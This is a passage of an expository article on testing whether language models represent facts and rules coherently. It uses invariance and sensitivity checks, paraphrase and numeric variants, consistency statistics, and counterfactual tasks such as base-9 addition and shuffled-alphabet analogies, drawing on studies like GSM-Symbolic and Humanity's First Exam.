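# Cross-Domain Transfer and Counterfactual Consistency as Tests of Coherent Representation in Language Models

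## Coherent representation and how behaviour can test it

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a continuation, one word or piece of a word at a time. People mostly judge these models by asking them questions and counting the right answers. Research on coherent representation examines whether a model that gets one question right has the underlying fact or rule in a form it can use for the next question too, which the count doesn't measure. For example, *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, correctly totalled three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three tries, but got the total for three chickens, two ducks and four geese wrong in all three. GPT-4 gets both right.

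An ordinary arithmetic test would probably have missed this. If the test contains only bare sums and questions about stationery, GPT-3 gets full marks. If it mixes many kinds of objects and reports only an average, a score of 90% could mean that the model slips at random on one question in ten or that it fails every question about birds. Distinguishing these cases requires groups of matched questions, which repeat the same problem with one thing changed, and a score for each group as well as for each question.

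*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 current models on 544 prompts that people find easy, arranged in families of four. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. On a stricter score, which requires success across repeated tries and close variants, they averaged 85.8%. Scattered slips could account for most of that drop, since a model that slips at random on 3% of questions will get four in a row right only about 89% of the time (0.97 to the fourth power). Visual perception also produced 73% of the wrong answers, and a model that misreads a picture may still understand counting. The GPT-3 case is more suspicious because all the errors fell on one side, although three tries per question is a tiny sample.

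Five terms come up in nearly all of this work. In *pretraining*, developers feed a model huge amounts of text and adjust its internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the word that comes next. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller, chosen set of material. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces answers, people or another program score them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. *Chain-of-thought* is the working a model writes out before its final answer. A *probe* is a small classifier, separate from the model, that researchers train to read a piece of information from the model's internal activity.

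### States, invariance and sensitivity

A *representation* is a pattern inside a model that carries information about something, such as a fact, rule or state, and that the model uses to produce its answers. The second condition matters because a probe might find the number of chickens in the model's activity even though the model computes its total from something else. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) discusses criteria from Harding that include both conditions and also require that the pattern can misrepresent things. A representation is *coherent* when the model uses the same one wherever that fact, rule or state applies, so that its answers are consistent with one another.

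A little notation makes this testable. Let x be an input, say the question about pencils, pens and erasers. Let φ(x) be its *state*, meaning everything in x that matters for the answer. Here the state is the list of quantities (3, 2, 4), and the kind of object is not part of it. Let g be the rule that takes a state to an answer, in this case addition. If the model's answer f(x) depends only on the state, and follows the rule, then

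f(x) = g(φ(x)).

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) similarly treats a world model as a structure of states implicit in the data.

Two predictions follow from f(x) = g(φ(x)). The first is *invariance*, which means the answer stays the same when only irrelevant features of the question change. If inputs x and x′ have the same state, then φ(x) = φ(x′), so g receives the same input both times and f(x) must equal f(x′). ("9" and "nine things" count as the same answer.) The second is *sensitivity*, which means the answer changes correctly when a relevant condition changes. If x′ has a different state, f(x′) must equal g(φ(x′)), so adding a fourth pencil must raise the total to ten. Some changes of state don't change the answer. Swapping one pencil for a pen leaves the total at nine, so a model that gives a different total is wrong.

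Neither prediction is much use without the other. A program that prints "9" for every input is perfectly invariant, and it even gets the pencils and the chickens right, but it still prints "9" when one pencil is added. A program that adds correctly when the text mentions stationery, and prints "9" otherwise, passes any sensitivity test that uses only stationery. It fails when the same quantities appear in another domain, answering 11 for five pencils, two pens and four erasers but 9 for five chickens, two ducks and four geese.

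Real models do have habits of this kind, such as a tendency to choose whichever option comes first. *Consistency Without Alignment* (2026) corrects for them by measuring how often a model makes the same choice when the options appear in two different orders, then subtracting the agreement that the model's general preference among options would have produced anyway. A model that always gives the same answer therefore scores zero.

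The tester chooses φ and can choose it badly. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) compares two short scenarios in which Ali turns around. In one, Chicago is north of Ali, and in the other, a painting is. Turning doesn't change compass directions, so if only those matter, the two scenarios should be equally easy. Studdiford and Lupyan suggest that a painting brings to mind an indoor scene, where people don't usually think in compass directions. The people they tested also did somewhat worse with nearby objects than with distant cities. A failure of invariance therefore shows that the answer depends on something outside the tester's φ, but not that this dependence is unreasonable.

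Failure is also more conclusive than success. When a model repeatedly breaks one of the two predictions, the equation does not describe its answers on those inputs, though the cause may be a performance error rather than a lack of competence. When a model passes, the equation may still misdescribe its internal processing. A model with a separate, correct adding routine for every kind of object would give the same answers as a model with one routine for all of them. Kumar and colleagues note that GPT-4's success with chickens could come from a single general procedure or just from better coverage.

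### Accuracy, consistency and transfer

*Accuracy* is agreement with the facts. *Consistency* is agreement among a model's answers to related questions, whether or not the answers are correct. *Transfer* is applying something known or learned in one subject or setting to another, and it is *cross-domain* when the two are different subjects. A model can easily do well on one of these and badly on another. The table gives the totals that four imaginary models might produce, first for the three pencils, two pens and four erasers, then for the three chickens, two ducks and four geese.

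| | Same total for the birds | Different total for the birds |
|---|---|---|
| **Right about the stationery** | 9 and 9 | 9 and 10 |
| **Wrong about the stationery** | 10 and 10 | 10 and 8 |

The model that answers "10 and 10" is consistent but wrong, perhaps because it always counts one thing too many. It is less accurate than the "9 and 10" model, which gets half its answers right. But the "10 and 10" model's answers are more consistent with each other and may well come from a single faulty rule. The "9 and 10" model shows a failure of transfer, because it can do the sum for stationery but does not apply it to birds.

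The "9 and 9" model's answers are both correct, but they cannot establish transfer on their own, since it might have learned the two sums separately. A better test is to correct one answer and see whether the other changes. Suppose a developer trains the "10 and 10" model to give nine for the stationery, without mentioning birds. If its total for the birds also falls to nine, the correction transferred, and the two answers very probably had a common source. If the total for the birds stays at ten, the model had two rules that happened to share an error.

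Consistency without accuracy also occurs in practice. *Consistency Without Alignment* tested seven models under three scoring rules, and in all 21 combinations the models' responses depended on the items themselves, not only on habitual preferences among the options. Taken alone, that would suggest the models were doing the task, but the paper's title describes them as "indistinguishable from random".

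Probabilities allow a finer check, because they have to obey certain laws whatever the facts are. Suppose a model puts the chance of rain at 50%, the chance that a match is cancelled at 80% if it rains, and at 10% if it stays dry. By the law of total probability the overall chance of cancellation is then

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45.

If the model says 60% when asked directly, its judgments miss the law by 0.15, and nobody needs to know the weather to see it. *Latent Coherence* (2026) uses gaps of this sort and separates two causes. The model's answers may wobble with the wording of the question, which the paper calls instability, or its judgments may be inconsistent under every wording, which it calls incoherence. To find out which, the researchers put a subset of the questions in three wordings and write each gap as

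r = μ + e,

where μ is the part that persists and e is noise from the wording. Gaps of 0.15, −0.12 and −0.03 average to zero, so there is a lot of noise and no sign of a persistent conflict. Gaps of 0.15, 0.14 and 0.16 are a real inconsistency. An average of three noisy numbers still contains some noise (a third of the variance), so the estimate of the persistent part subtracts that before anything counts as incoherence.

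It matters for coherent representation whether a model's answers change with the wording of a question or conflict under every wording. In the first case, the model might have one underlying judgment and report it badly. In the second, rewording the question will not remove the conflict. Even a model whose judgments are fully consistent can still be wrong, for example about whether it will rain.

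### Three uses of "counterfactual"

Researchers use the word "counterfactual" for three different things, and results about one of them say little about the others.

A *counterfactual task* is a familiar task under changed rules. The standard example is addition in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8 and a carry happens at nine, so 36 + 45 is 82 instead of 81. In the notation above, the digits on the page stay the same and g changes. A model that can only reproduce ordinary base-10 addition will write 81.

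A *counterfactual question* is about what would have happened if one premise had been different. For example, a dropped match sets fire to a shed, and the heat cracks a window. Would the window have cracked if the match had been wet? The rules of the world stay fixed, and one event in the story changes. Answering correctly requires working out what depended on that event and keeping everything else the same. The shed was still made of wood, and somebody still dropped the match. The original story also remains true, so a model is wrong if it now answers that there was no fire in that story.

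In the third use, a researcher makes a minimal edit to an input, often a single word, and compares the answers. Studdiford and Lupyan call these edits "minimal counterfactual changes". In one version, the soup is on the stove, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets warmer. In the other, the soup is on the table when Ali turns on the stove, and the better completion is that the soup gets colder. Nothing in the second version is contrary to fact, and the model need not see the first. A plainer word for such an edited question is *variant*. Both the models and the people in that study tended to do well on the stove version and badly on the table version. This is a failure of sensitivity, because the state had changed but the answers often did not change with it.

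### Where the idea comes from

The requirement that abilities come in connected groups predates language models. Fodor and Pylyshyn called it *systematicity* in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They observed that English speakers who understand "John loves the girl" also understand "the girl loves John". Someone who had learned English by memorising an enormous phrase book could easily understand one sentence but not the other, because any part of a phrase book can be learned without the rest. They wrote that minds are not "punctate", meaning made up of unrelated abilities.

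Fodor and Pylyshyn took it as obvious that people who can think one thought can also think related ones, and they inferred from this systematicity that thoughts have structure. If the thought that John loves the girl and the thought that the girl loves John consist of the same parts in a different arrangement, and each part means roughly the same in both, then the ability to think one brings the ability to think the other. If each thought is a single unstructured item, the connection is unexplained. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that connectionism, the theory that the mind is a network of simple units whose connections change with experience, left out structured representations and so could not explain systematicity, unless the network merely implemented a system of symbols. Quite a few network models had appeared in reply by 1994, when *On being systematically connectionist* found it generally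 unclear whether they met the challenge. Research on language models, which are also neural networks, runs the argument in the other direction, because their systematicity is in doubt.

The British philosopher Gareth Evans proposed a related principle, the *generality constraint*, in 1982. In an example from *Generalized generality and non-propositional attitudes* (Grzankowski, 2022), someone who can think that Sally is tall and that Mary is short can also think that Sally is short and that Mary is tall. Evans contrasted this with the way the brain locates a sound. That computation involves the speed of sound and the distance between the ears, but there is no reason to expect the system that does it to represent the speed of light. An adding procedure that worked for stationery but not for poultry would be more like this system than like thought.

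Philosophers still disagree about how strict the constraint should be. Evans allowed that it might be "an ideal, to which our actual system of thoughts only approximately conforms". Clapp and Duhau, in *Varieties of the generality constraint*, point out that it doesn't settle what counts as being able to have a thought, what having one involves, or how many of the possible substitutions a thinker must manage. Even people seem to fail the strictest reading, while the loosest is close to trivial. *The generality of particular thought* rejects the strong version and defends a weaker one. Anyone designing a test for a language model must likewise decide which variants are fair and how many a model must get right.

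Herrmann and Levinstein turn these ideas into standards for language models. For an internal representation to count as belief-like, they propose, it should do reasonably well on four things, all of them matters of degree:

- accuracy, on questions where the model ought to know the answer;
- coherence, so that it respects logic and survives rephrasing;
- uniformity, so that the same way of reading it works for cities, numbers and people alike;
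- use, so that the model's output actually depends on it.

Herrmann and Levinstein use an experiment to argue against relying on accuracy alone. Earlier researchers had trained probes that scored well at telling true statements from false ones, but on data that contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Coherence alone is also too weak, because a pattern that tracks what most Westerners believe could be just as coherent as one that tracks the truth.

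A coherent representation, as defined above, must meet the last three criteria but need not be accurate, since a model may apply a false rule everywhere. Herrmann and Levinstein include accuracy partly because true beliefs would help explain why models succeed at anything, and they treat detecting systematically false beliefs as a later step.

They also doubt that behaviour alone can reveal stable beliefs in a language model, and would rather examine its internal values, all of which researchers can read and alter. They mention that a standard model begins each new conversation in the same condition, with no memory of the last. This helps behavioural tests, because a researcher can ask the question about pencils and the one about chickens in separate conversations without the first answer affecting the second.

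## Asking the same question in other words and numbers

The simplest test of coherent representation is to ask a model the same question in different forms. The tester might paraphrase the problem, rename the people in it, reverse the order of the answer options, or give a molecule's formula instead of its name. None of these edits changes the state φ(x), so the model's answer should stay the same. Changing three pencils to seven does change the state and the correct total, but not the steps that lead to it. A tester can score a paraphrase by checking whether the two answers agree, even if nobody knows the right answer, but needs a new answer key when the numbers change.

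Questions about opinions and values have no answer key, so they can be scored only on whether the answers agree. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) reports that eight of nine models answered paraphrases of such questions consistently 100% of the time, the ninth about 90%, and people about 85%. At least one model was less consistent when the order of the options changed. When the researchers reversed the options on a question about attention to politics, the share choosing one category moved by 10.6 points for a Mistral model and by half a point or less for three others.

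### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch, D’Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, gave this requirement a formal definition. Let Z be something that should not influence the answer, such as a film's genre when the task is to guess a reviewer's star rating from the text. Let X(z) be the input that would have existed if Z had taken the value z and everything else had stayed the same. A predictor f is *counterfactually invariant* to Z if

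f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

for all values z and z′, with exceptions only on inputs that have probability zero. Replacing "Adam Sandler", a comedy actor, with "Hugh Grant", a romance actor, should leave the predicted rating alone.

Nobody can check this directly with ordinary data, which does not include the review that the same person would have written of the same film in another genre. Veitch and colleagues therefore derive conditions that can be tested with ordinary data. In the film example, the reviewer's rating shapes the text, so an invariant predictor's outputs must be independent of genre among reviews with the same rating. The condition can be different when the text shapes the label, as when shoppers read a product review and vote on whether it helped. A predictor can meet the right condition without being invariant, because the condition only concerns patterns across many texts, while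 invariance must hold for each text. Testing language models is easier because testers write the variants themselves. A template with a blank for the name gives them X(z) for any name they choose.

The paper also connects invariance to performance in new domains. Suppose the training data contain only films with at least 100 reviews, and the only horror films that attract so many are excellent ones. Signs that a film is horror then predict a high rating, and a model that relies on them will overrate ordinary horror films when it is applied to all films. Veitch and colleagues consider pairs of domains that have the same causal structure and overall mix of ratings, and differ only in this accidental link between genre and rating. They prove that the invariant predictor with the lowest expected error in the training domain also has the lowest expected error of any invariant predictor in the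 new domain. When the text shapes the label, the proof needs extra assumptions.

This guarantee only compares invariant predictors with one another, and a predictor that gives every film three stars is invariant too. Invariance can also discard useful information. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer, more detailed review, which is more helpful, but a predictor that is invariant to enthusiasm must ignore the extra detail even if it would help in every domain. The theorems also apply only to predictors that minimise error on one labelled task. They don't cover a general-purpose language model, though passing a paraphrase test is some reason to expect such a model to do well elsewhere.

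### Scoring a group of variants

Suppose a tester asks 20 questions in five wordings each, and three models all get 95 of the 100 answers right. Model A misses one question in all five wordings and gives the same wrong answer every time. Model B misses five different questions, each in a different wording. Model C misses five different questions, all in the fifth wording.

| | Mean accuracy | Accuracy on the worst wording | Questions right in all five wordings | Pairs of wordings that agree |
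|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | 95% | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| **Model B** | 95% | 95% | 75% | 90% |
| **Model C** | 95% | 75% | 75% | 90% |

Mean accuracy doesn't distinguish these models. Model A has a gap in its knowledge but is perfectly coherent about it. Model B's errors might be due entirely to chance. Only worst-case accuracy reveals Model C's problem with one wording.

Raw agreement needs a correction, because a model can agree with itself out of habit. A common one is Cohen's kappa,

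κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement that chance would produce. Take a model that says "yes" to 90% of yes-or-no questions in either wording. Its answers would agree 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time even if it ignored the questions. If the observed agreement is 91%, then κ is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. *Consistency Without Alignment* subtracts habitual preferences in much the same spirit. When the answer could be any number, chance agreement is usually close to zero and the correction hardly matters.

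The all-variants-correct score is easy to misread, because random slips alone pull it down, as in the earlier case of four questions in a row. A model with 97% accuracy and independent errors gets five variants of a question all right with probability

0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86.

A fall of that size is therefore not evidence of incoherence by itself, and the score could hardly be lower. If 3% of answers are wrong and each question has five variants, at most 15% of questions can contain an error, so the all-correct score must be between 85% and 97%. It is closer to 97% when the errors are concentrated in the same few questions. A model with a few consistent gaps in its knowledge will therefore score higher than one that makes the same number of errors at random, which makes the score hard to interpret as a measure of coherence.

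### Separating random errors from bad wordings

The way to find out is to ask each wording many times, in separate conversations. Models normally choose each next word partly at random, so the answers can vary. Let p_j be the model's chance of answering wording j correctly and p̄ the average across wordings. The variance of a single right-or-wrong answer then splits into two parts:

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p_j(1 − p_j) + variance of p_j.

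The average of p_j(1 − p_j) measures random error within a wording, and the variance of p_j measures how much accuracy depends on the wording. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 80% of the time across two wordings. If it scores 80% on both, the two terms are 0.16 and 0, so the wording makes no difference to accuracy. If it scores 100% on one and 60% on the other, the terms are 0.12 and 0.04, so a quarter of the total variance comes from the wording. Asking the question once in each wording could not distinguish these cases.

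The number of repeats needed depends on the size of the difference to be detected. With 20 repeats and a true rate of 80%, the standard error is about 9 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a gap between 100% and 60% but not one between 85% and 75%. Repeats also help only if the model's output is partly random. Under *greedy decoding*, where the model always takes the most probable next word, asking again gives practically the same answer, so a wrong answer that is barely the most probable looks the same as one with nearly all the probability.

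### GSM-Symbolic

The best-known study of this kind is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024). It started from GSM8K, a popular set of more than 8,000 grade-school maths problems that were probably in many models' training data. In one of these problems, 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and a tube of bouncy balls make 62 toys in total, and the solver has to find the number of balls (14). The researchers turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, then filled each template 50 times to make 50 versions of the 100-question set. They used greedy decoding and took one answer per variant.

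The researchers tested 25 models, with eight worked examples before each question. Scores on the best and worst sets of rewritten questions were more than 12 points apart for Gemma2-9B and around 15 points apart for Phi-3.5-mini. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was toward the high end of the scores on the rewrites, possibly because some originals had leaked into the training data. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. When the researchers added a clause that looked relevant but did not affect the answer, they reported drops of up to 65%. They hypothesized that the models could not reason logically and were copying steps from their training data.

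The variation between sets is the weakest part of this evidence. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts) points out that even a model that reasons the same way every time will make some arithmetic slips, so its score will vary. If a model has probability p of solving each question, its score on 100 questions has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/100). Phi-3.5-mini averaged 82.1% on the rewrites, so its standard deviation is 3.8 points. The best and worst of 50 random sets typically lie about 4.5 standard deviations apart, or 17 points, so chance alone could explain the observed gap of 15 points.

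The drop from the originals is harder to dismiss, but the rewrites also had harder arithmetic. The toy template draws its total from between 100 and 500, so it cannot produce the original 62. The ICLR Blogposts analysis estimates that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums in this problem right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% with numbers closer to the original. That 4.5-point difference is most of the 5.9-point drop that Phi-3.5-mini showed on the whole test. For Llama-3-8B, the same calculation gives a difference of only 0.8 points, and both figures come from a single template.

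Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, checked the full set of questions and found that the numbers do tend to be larger than in the originals. They also reran 20 of the models with a statistical method that gives each template its own level of difficulty, so that 50 versions of one problem don't count as 50 independent pieces of evidence. Only eight of the 20 showed a significant change, and in four of those eight the effect disappeared after allowing for the size of the numbers.

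The remaining failures had different causes. Phi-2's drop disappeared when the model wrote a short program and a computer did the arithmetic, which suggests that it had set the problems up correctly and then miscalculated. Gemma-2b's drop disappeared when the worked examples listed the given quantities under a heading, so the model may have been losing track of which number belonged to what. Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B were the only models for which Długosz and colleagues found no explanation except the repetition of learned patterns.

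The other 12 models may still have been affected, because with only 100 original questions, a real drop of a few points could easily fail to reach significance. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual error bars are too small on benchmarks of this size, which makes it easier to mistake noise for an effect. The count of 21 models out of 25 is also weaker evidence than it seems, because all 25 answered the same 100 originals. If those had easier numbers, every model got the same advantage.

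Adding irrelevant clauses had the largest effect. GPT-4o, the best performer in the original study, fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated this test in March 2026 with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple, where most of the original team worked, had released its rewritten problems but not the versions with irrelevant clauses, so Opus wrote a new clause for each of 1,000 rewritten problems. After malformed questions were dropped, 945 remained, and the models' scores on them fell about as far as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then filtered the clauses, keeping only those that were truly irrelevant, such as a bulk discount for orders larger than the one in the question. It rejected clauses that a sensible reader might act on, such as one saying that three of a basketball player's baskets were later confirmed as two-pointers instead of three-pointers.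 On the remaining 117 questions, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, and no drop was distinguishable from zero.

This is a serious problem for the original interpretation, since GPT-4o was one of the models that recovered. It had mostly been treating the extra information as if it mattered, as people usually expect readers to do. In the terms used here, the testers had chosen the wrong φ. The rerun's sample of 117 questions is too small to exclude a drop of two or three points, and the two models that audited the clauses often disagreed (kappa 0.32). But the drops were indistinguishable from zero under either auditor's selection, even though the stricter auditor kept 12% of the clauses and the more lenient one kept 36%.

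### One molecule in two notations

Chemistry offers a cleaner case because two notations can describe exactly the same molecule, with no ambiguity. Chemists can write ethanol by its systematic name or as CCO in SMILES, a notation that represents atoms and bonds in a line of text. In *Inconsistency of LLMs in Molecular Representations*, Yan, Chen and Cho (2025) gave models the same chemistry problems in both forms. State-of-the-art general models of the time made the same prediction for both forms in at most 1% of cases.

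Low accuracy can explain part of such a figure. When the answer is a molecule, there are so many possible wrong answers that two of them will rarely match. But a model that converted both notations into one internal description of the molecule should make the same mistake in both, so the result is still evidence against a shared representation.

Fine-tuning on the paired data did not remove the inconsistency. Yan, Chen and Cho then added a training penalty that grows with the difference between the model's probabilities under the two notations. This improved agreement but not accuracy. The training had moved the models towards the "10 and 10" case in the pencils and chickens example, where the answers match but are wrong. High agreement is therefore weaker evidence when developers have trained for it directly.

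### Humanity's First Exam

The most recent large test, Humanity's First Exam, combines variants with repeated sampling. Kelly and colleagues at Google wrote new seed questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept a seed only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries. Because the 544 prompts come from questions chosen for these failures, the scores don't estimate error rates on easy questions in general.

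*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) describes 136 families of prompts, each with a seed prompt and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the underlying logic. A model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly in four attempts each, for a total of 16 correct answers. The five best of the 18 models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 85.8% on this stricter score. The top model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% on the stricter score. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7% on the stricter score, and the weakest model scored 18.6%.

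The drop resembles the one in the five-variant example, but the arithmetic is different with 16 answers. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were independent, it would complete only 0.978¹⁶, or 70%, of the families, but it completed 92.4%. Its errors must cluster on a few prompts or families that it repeatedly gets wrong, while it handles the rest very reliably. Errors must also cluster for the top five as a group, since a model with 97% accuracy and independent errors would complete about 61% of the families.

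The best models therefore fail mainly because of something in particular prompts, usually the picture, rather than through random slips. Faisal attributes 73% of wrong answers to visual perception overall, and gives figures of 31% for misjudged positions, directions and paths and 23% for miscounted objects. One prompt shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. A model that fails on this sign every time but succeeds on the other three versions has failed the test of invariance, but possibly only because it misread the image. Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning before the answer helped far less on visual prompts than on text and symbols, as one would expect if the information was already wrong when the reasoning began.

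The top five models solved every family at least once. The human raters who checked the seeds averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the best models, though they did not take the same 16-answer test. The test covers little of the reasoning relevant to coherent representation. Only two of the 136 families deal with causes and hypotheticals, and none deal with structural analogies, although that category was planned.

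## Changing the rules of a familiar task

A counterfactual task changes a problem's rule g, not just its wording or numbers, to test whether the model has a general method that it can adjust. Such a change can easily lower scores, but the drop is hard to interpret because the new rule may also be harder or rarer than the old one, or contradict something the model knows.

### One task under two sets of conditions

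Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, write a task as a function f that takes an input x to an output y under conditions w:

y = f_w(x).

For addition, x is a pair of written numbers and w includes the number base. The paper calls w a "world model", but here that means only the rules that apply. The default conditions are those that most written examples of the task share, such as base 10, and counterfactual conditions change at least one of them. A model with a general procedure for f should score about equally well under both sets of conditions.

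In base 10, 27 + 62 is 89, because 7 + 2 is 9 and 2 + 6 is 8. Base 9 has no digit for nine, so 7 + 2 leaves a 0 in the units column and carries 1. The next column is 2 + 6 + 1, which is also nine, so it leaves a 0 and carries 1, making the answer 100. The method is the same in both bases, except that a column carries at nine in base 9 and at ten in base 10.

The comparison is fair only if the two versions are about equally hard. Wu and colleagues admit that they can't guarantee this, since there may be no objective measure of difficulty. The arithmetic test also has a small imbalance. Every base-9 sum involves a carry, because they kept only sums whose answer differs from the base-10 answer, while about a quarter of random two-digit sums in base 10 involve none. The imbalance hardly matters for GPT-4, which scored 98.2% in base 10. Even if all its errors fell on sums with a carry, it would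 have got about 97.6% of those right.

A model might also fail because it did not understand the new rule. Wu and colleagues therefore add a *comprehension check*, a much simpler question that the model can answer only if it has understood the changed conditions. For base 9, they ask which number follows a given one. The number after 28, for example, is 30 in base 9 but 29 in base 10.

Half of the 200 check questions were of this kind. The other half used numbers ending in 0, where the answer is the same in any base (21 comes after 20). A model that ignored the instruction and counted in base 10 would score 50% on the base-9 check. Claude 1.3 scored 47.5% and Google's PaLM-2 scored 53.5%, so their failures at base-9 addition may only mean that they never adopted the rule. GPT-4 scored 90%, which shows that it mostly adopted the rule, although it could have missed up to one in five of the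 questions that required a carry.

### Scores on eleven tasks

Wu and colleagues applied this design to 11 tasks. Three are formal: adding numbers, working out what a program prints, and writing a program. Two concern language: finding the subject and verb of a sentence when the word order changes, and judging whether a conclusion follows from premises. Two are spatial, two are musical, and two come from games. The table gives some of GPT-4's scores when it was prompted to think step by step.

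| Task | What changed | Default | Changed rule | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | Base 9 instead of base 10 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Predicting a program's output | Lists count from 1 instead of 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Logical deduction | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |
| Placing objects in a room | Compass directions turned by 90° | 98.0% | 24.0% | 100% |
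| Drawing an object with code | Object upside down | 86.0% | 51.0% | 99.0% |
| Naming a note in a famous tune | Other keys instead of C major | 64.3% | 44.9% | 94.3% |
| Judging whether chess openings are legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
| Completing a trio in the card game SET | Opposite rule for one attribute | 100% | 61.0% | 96.0% |

The room task gives the clearest sign that a model can state a rule correctly without applying it. The prompt defined each compass direction as a pair of coordinates, and GPT-4 had to repeat these definitions and then give the positions of three objects in the same reply. It repeated the definitions correctly every time. But when the prompt rotated the directions by 180°, GPT-4 placed all three objects correctly in only 9 of 100 rooms, fewer than the roughly 17 expected from random placement.

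Without the instruction to think step by step, GPT-4 scored 82.3% in base 8 and 63.0% in base 16, which are common in computing, but only 23.4% in base 9 and 38.4% in base 11, which are rare. Closeness to the familiar base 10 did not help here, since GPT-4 scored lower in base 9 than in base 8. Telling GPT-4 to think step by step raised its scores in the other three bases but lowered its base 8 score to 60.2%. Wu and colleagues suggest that this instruction can hurt when a model has memorised answers without learning how to derive them.

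All of these models date from 2023, so their scores should not be taken as those of current models. When the prompt included 16 worked examples, GPT-4 got 88.4% of base-9 sums right, against 99.9% in base 10, which cut the gap from about 60 points to 11.5. In base 8, it reached 97.3% with only one example. Developers have since trained models extensively to write out their working, which should help with base 9 for much the same reason as the examples did, though it may not help with every changed rule.

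### Analogies in altered alphabets

If a b c d changes to a b c e, what should i j k l change to? Most people answer i j k m. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Webb, Holyoak and Lu gave GPT-3 puzzles like this and other kinds of analogy, and it did better than the average student on most types. They concluded that the model had acquired an ability to reason by analogy without training for it.

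But the ordinary alphabet is extremely common in training text. Hodel and West (*Response*, 2023) and Lewis and Mitchell (*Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*) therefore wrote puzzles with shuffled alphabets, which the prompt spells out. One of Hodel and West's alphabets ends with u o p d i c s e. If the rule is to replace the last letter of a string with the next letter in that alphabet, p d i c should become p d i s. A model that uses the ordinary alphabet instead would answer p d i d.

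Lewis and Mitchell (2024) ran a larger study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, in which they moved between 2 and 20 letters or replaced the letters with symbols. On the simplest puzzles, people averaged 75.4% across all the alphabets, compared with 48.8% for GPT-3 and 45.2% for GPT-4. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models' scores fell with the altered ones, most steeply with symbols. The difference was smaller on more complicated puzzles, where people scored 26% to 36% and the models scored lower.

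In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that the failures came from counting. They argued that a model must convert each letter into its position in the new alphabet to solve such a puzzle, and that language models are known to count badly. They let GPT-4 write and run code, which it typically used to look up positions. It then solved 70 of 120 puzzles, about as well as people did, whereas GPT-4 without code did significantly worse. Almost half of the remaining errors followed some other valid rule, such as swapping the second and fourth letters when the intended rule was to sort them.

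One group of ten puzzles supports the counting explanation particularly well. In these, GPT-4 had to extend a sequence by a letter two places further on. It used code to measure the jump in only one of them, which was also the only one it got right.

Lewis and Mitchell reject this explanation because a solver only needs to know that s follows c in the shuffled alphabet, not that c is the 24th letter. When they asked GPT-4 directly for the next letter, it was right every time, even for letters that had moved, and it named the previous letter correctly in 97% of such cases. Their objection is good for puzzles that involve only neighbouring letters, but weaker when the jump is two places.

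The experiment with code changed both GPT-4's ability to count and how much it reasoned in writing. The prompt without code told GPT-4 to give only the answer, whereas with code it usually reasoned at length. Either the counting or the written reasoning could have caused the improvement, and Webb and colleagues did not test written reasoning without code.

Lewis and Mitchell showed that the models' success with the ordinary alphabet did not carry over to new alphabets when the models had to answer immediately. GPT-4 failed even though it could read the new order. Webb and colleagues showed that GPT-4 could often find and apply the right relation in a shuffled alphabet when it could work through the problem before answering, so it had some general grasp of these analogies. It is still unclear whether counting was the main obstacle.

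Counting cannot explain a second result from Lewis and Mitchell. They used grids of digits such as

2 2 2
5 5 5
6 6 _

and moved the blank from the bottom right to a random position. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 47.7%, while people went from 71.5% to 77.1%. Moving the blank adds no counting, and in a simple grid GPT-4 could say where the blank was in all nine positions. Replacing the digits with symbols made almost no difference (79.2%), at least in puzzles that don't depend on numerical order. GPT-4 may have learned to continue patterns from their end, and so had trouble filling a gap in the middle.

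### False rules in competition mathematics

In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested small models that had been through reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. They trained two versions of Qwen2.5, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), on MATH, a set of competition problems. The training rewarded correct final answers.

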